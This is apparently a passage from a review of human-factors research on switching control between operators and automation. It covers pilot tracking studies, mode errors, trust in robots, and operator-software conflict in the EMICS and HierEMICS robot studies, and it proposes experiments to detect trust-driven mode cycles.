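Switching control on a timer removes the feedback, which makes it easier to see how switching itself affects people. Scallen and colleagues gave six pilots, who averaged about 3,700 flying hours, a tracking task that alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 s. Each pilot completed nine five-minute trials, one for every combination of switching interval and tracking difficulty. The pilots tracked best with 15 s intervals, and significantly better than with 60 s intervals. They also reported more time pressure and mental effort with the short intervals, although those differences fell just short of statistical significance.

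This doesn't necessarily mean that switching helped the pilots. In the first 15 s after each return to manual control, they tracked about equally well whatever the cycle length. Tracking was worse over longer turns because it deteriorated as they went on. Short manual turns may have ended before the pilots got worse, in which case a short rest would have helped as much as a change of mode.

Most of the five pilots who fully answered a questionnaire said that automating the tracking reduced their workload, but they found the switching between modes moderately distracting. Three said that immediately after taking over, they couldn't track as well as they were able to. The pilots were only moderately good at telling the three cycle lengths apart, so an operator's impression of how often a robot changes modes may be a poor substitute for a log.

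Prinzel describes a similar experiment by Hadley and colleagues with nine participants. Tracking was again best with 15 s turns, but workload ratings were significantly higher. The researchers also measured the P300, a brain response that typically appears about a third of a second after a noticeable event and tends to be smaller and later when people are busy. In the seconds after each switch, the P300 response to occasional high tones was much smaller and later with 15 s turns than with longer ones. This suggests that frequent switching left people with less attention for other things, even while their tracking improved.

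In the EEG experiment, the adaptive group experienced switches about as often as people who received the same switches at the wrong moments, but reported less workload. The harm from switching therefore seems to depend on timing as well as the number of switches. A search robot might interrupt its operator every 15 s without much harm if the operator was ready for each handover. Trust does not guarantee that readiness, because an operator can lose trust in the robot during a radio call.

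Scallen and colleagues studied such short turns because they feared an adaptive system could produce them by itself. Suppose a pilot is overloaded and the software takes over a task. The pilot's performance soon recovers, so the software gives the task back. The effort of picking it up again then overloads the pilot, and the software takes over once more. They warn of "a potentially uncontrollable oscillation" and propose a minimum time between switches. But a timer controlled the switching in their experiment, so it couldn't show whether such an oscillation would occur.

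### Forgetting which mode is active

Frequent switching can also leave people unsure who is in control. In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), students had to keep the water levels in two reservoirs within limits while watching a set of gauges and responding to a coloured bar. Only the gauge task could change modes. Depending on the condition, the student made all the switches, the software automated the task and left the student to take it back, or the software switched it in both directions. The software based its switches on the student's performance.

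Students often responded to gauges that the software was already handling. These mode errors made up a larger share of responses when the software started the switches, particularly when it switched in both directions. Overall performance was highest when the software automated the gauges and students decided when to take them back, but students relied heavily on automation in this arrangement.

In a second experiment, the software signalled when to change modes and the student made the change. This reduced the proportion of mode errors compared with letting the software automate the gauges by itself. Switching only if performance kept changing after it crossed the threshold also helped. Performance improved without heavy use of automation, but results on the secondary task were slightly worse.

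A mode error on a gauge does little harm, but an operator who believes the robot is steering, when the software handed over control five seconds ago, may not intervene as it rolls toward a stairwell. Montgomery's results support requiring the operator to confirm a handover, provided that the robot can stop and wait.

### Operators who choose the mode themselves

In experiments on robots driven through a slalom course, only the operators switched modes. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, let each operator choose between an autonomous mode and a shared mode, in which the operator drove with some protection against collisions. The experimenters decided in advance when the autonomous robot would become unreliable and sometimes turn the wrong way.

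Drops in reliability affected operators' trust and when and how often they switched modes. Because the experimenters caused the drops, the changes in switching were a response to the robot and not just habit. At least some of this switching was probably useful adaptation, since an operator has good reason to take over from a robot that is turning the wrong way.

In a statistical analysis, people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. If that holds generally, the loop between trust and autonomy is harder to predict than the search robot example suggests. An operator who drives badly might trust the robot less as a result, so the trust target in manual mode would depend partly on the operator's skill.

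Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust during the run because a single rating at the end would not show how it changed. Yanco, one of the researchers, summarises the results in a set of slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*. Early drops in reliability affected trust differently from later ones. Displaying the robot's confidence in itself led people to change modes more often and raised their workload, but made no difference to their trust.

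The display also helped operators choose modes more sensibly by showing when the robot was likely to fail, so the extra switching looks like adaptation. Yanco recommends showing such feedback only when the robot is failing, which would presumably preserve most of the benefit and spare the operator some work.

Age could explain some of the differences between the groups, because the 12 people without the display averaged 37 years old and the 16 with it averaged 22. The finding about trust is also unsettled, because the project report on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, states that status feedback can improve trust. The report matches the study only in finding that feedback increases workload.

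If trust did stay the same while switching increased, the extra takeovers were not a sign of lost trust. A low switching rate can also be misleading. Gao and Lee's operators rarely switched within a trial, so whether they appeared trusting or distrustful would depend largely on the mode they had settled into.

These experiments collected nearly all the data a study of trust cycles would need, because operators rated their trust during the run and chose the mode freely. However, Yanco's slides summarise each run by the area under the trust curve. This is a reasonable measure of overall trust, but it would be almost the same for trust that stayed at 0.55 as for trust that swung between 0.50 and 0.60. Detecting a cycle would require comparing the individual ratings with the times of the mode changes.

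### When the operator and the software disagree

In the experiments by Chiou and colleagues, both the operator and a program called EMICS could change the robot's mode. EMICS compared the robot's forward speed with the speed an ideal planner would choose on the way to the goal. It changed the mode when the robot's speed stayed far below the planner's, whether the operator or the robot was in control.

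The first version used a single threshold. The researchers set it by replaying recordings of earlier runs in which only operators had changed modes and choosing the values that best reproduced the operators' switches. The limit was a smoothed shortfall of 0.07 m/s, for a robot with a top speed of 0.4 m/s. This version changed modes so often in a pilot test that the researchers abandoned it.

Tuning the software on recordings may partly explain the repeated switching. The robot's recorded motion stays the same whatever the software proposes, but in a real run each switch disturbs the motion, which can cause another shortfall and another switch. Setting a trust threshold from recorded sessions could lead to similar unexpected switching, because the recorded operator's trust can't respond to the new rule.

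The second version used fuzzy logic, which grades a shortfall as small, medium or large instead of comparing it with one limit. It also did not switch modes while the robot was reversing, since a driver who backs up is usually trying to get out of trouble. This version worked well in a simulation with 16 people. When the software made all the switches, it changed modes only about three times in a run of six and a half minutes. When operators could switch too, they and the software made an average of 13.6 switches, 1.3 of them by the software.

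The same people had averaged 10.4 mode changes in an earlier experiment in which only they could switch. Those who switched often in one experiment also did so in the other (correlation 0.85), so much of the switching seems to have been personal style. If one operator switches 20 times in a search and another only twice, the first operator's trust isn't necessarily unstable.

The result was less favorable in an experiment with a real robot and 12 people. Operators averaged 9.1 switches per run when only they could change modes. When the software could also change modes, the average total rose to 15.1, although the software made only 3.4 of those switches. If operators had reversed every switch the software made, the total would have risen by 6.8, or two changes for each software switch. It actually rose by 6.0. The averages can't prove that operators reversed the software's switches, but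 they are consistent with the conflict that Chiou and colleagues observed.

EMICS paused for a couple of seconds after each switch, but the conflict outlasted the pause because the operator still wanted to look at a hazard sign and the software's goal was still the middle of the room. A longer pause would have slowed the switching without resolving the conflict.

Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. Conflict may have slowed people down, or people who were already struggling may have triggered more switches.

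*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) presents a version called HierEMICS, designed to reduce the conflict by giving the software more information about the operator. It uses a webcam to judge from the operator's head position whether they are paying attention to the screen. It also uses the robot's direction and its distance from each possible goal to estimate where the operator is trying to send it.

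The software applies its rules in order of priority. If the operator looks away while the robot is driving itself, the robot continues to do so. If the operator looks away while steering a moving robot, the software takes over. An operator who is watching the screen and seems to be exploring keeps control, even if the robot is making no progress toward its original goal. The software considers the shortfall in speed only after these checks.

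Thirteen people used both versions in a simulated disaster site. Experimenters noted every apparent conflict, and participants said aloud when they felt one.

| Average per run | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Switches by the software | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Switches in total | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
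| Completion time | 283 s | 272 s |

Conflicts, switches and collisions differed significantly, but completion time and overall workload did not. (The paper gives the p-value for collisions as 0.23, but its test statistic corresponds to 0.023.) Eight people had collisions with EMICS and three with HierEMICS. Panagopoulos and colleagues attribute many of these collisions to conflict, because the software kept taking over the steering while operators were trying to avoid obstacles in tight spaces.

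HierEMICS made 6.1 fewer switches per run than EMICS, and operators made 5.7 fewer with it. These similar drops again suggest that operators were undoing the software's decisions.

HierEMICS doesn't seem to have been much better at choosing when to switch. The experimenters counted about 0.85 conflicts per switch by the software with either version, and the participants' count fell only from 0.77 to 0.69. The improvement therefore came mainly from the software switching less often. This gives a robot with a trust-based rule a reason to leave the mode alone when its software can't tell what the operator is doing.

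### Telling adaptation, cycling and conflict apart

The number of switches reveals little about their cause or their value. This table converts the results into the average time between switches:

| Experiment | What changed the mode | Time between switches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinzel, adaptive group, negative feedback | software, from EEG | 14 s | better tracking, less workload |
| Scallen and colleagues, shortest turns | timer | 15 s | better tracking, probably more effort |
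| Panagopoulos and colleagues, EMICS | operator and software | 10 s | frequent conflict |
| Panagopoulos and colleagues, HierEMICS | operator and software | 17 s | less conflict, fewer collisions |
| Chiou and colleagues, real robot | operator and software | 23 s | conflict |
| Chiou and colleagues, real robot | operator only | 36 s | faster than driving by hand throughout |

The EEG loop switched more often than the real robot did, and people did well with it. A limit on the switching rate based on one of these experiments could easily prevent useful switches in another.

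None of these experiments used an estimate of operator trust to choose the mode, so they can't show whether a loop like the search robot's would cycle in practice. The study by Mangalindan and colleagues used one to decide when the robot should ask for help, but neither its scores and final trust ratings nor the outcomes of the blended-control experiments can reveal a cycle. A direct test would need several measurements that these studies took separately or not at all.

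Conflict is the easiest pattern to detect. If the log records who made each switch, researchers can count how many of the software's switches the operator reverses within about ten seconds, and how many of the operator's switches the software reverses in the same time. In the search robot's two-threshold cycle, by contrast, the software makes all the switches.

To recognise adaptation, researchers need to know what was happening when the mode changed. Desai and colleagues could connect switching with reliability because they had scheduled the robot's failures. In a search experiment, researchers could place narrow doorways at known points and check whether handovers cluster there. They should also test whether the handovers help. For example, the software could carry out a randomly chosen half of the switches it proposes and withhold the rest, except for those that prevent damage, and the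 researchers could compare the half-minute of driving after each proposal. This would also show whether EMICS slowed people down or intervened more when they were already slow.

If the feedback loop causes the mode switching, the switching should continue when nothing outside the loop changes, such as in a long corridor where the robot drives equally well throughout. Trust should fall in autonomous mode and rise in manual mode, and the periods in each mode should be fairly regular in length. Random fluctuations in the trust estimate would instead produce periods of very uneven length, with a standard deviation roughly as large as the average. Regular switching alone doesn't show that the loop is the cause, since evenly spaced doorways would also produce it.

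The yoked design could test how the mode affects trust, which is the part of the loop that experiments have measured least. One operator would work with the trust-based rule, and a second would receive the same mode changes at the same times in the same building. If the second operator's trust also fell whenever the robot drove and recovered whenever it didn't, the mode itself would be changing trust. If the second operator's trust didn't follow this pattern, the first operator's cycle might have had another cause, or the two might respond differently, so the test would need many pairs. A third group that stayed in one mode would show whether the switching was worthwhile.

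Such an experiment would also have to last longer than most of these did. The runs with real and simulated robots lasted about five to seven minutes, but a single cycle would take more than five and a half minutes given the time constants that Williams and colleagues' data imply for most people.
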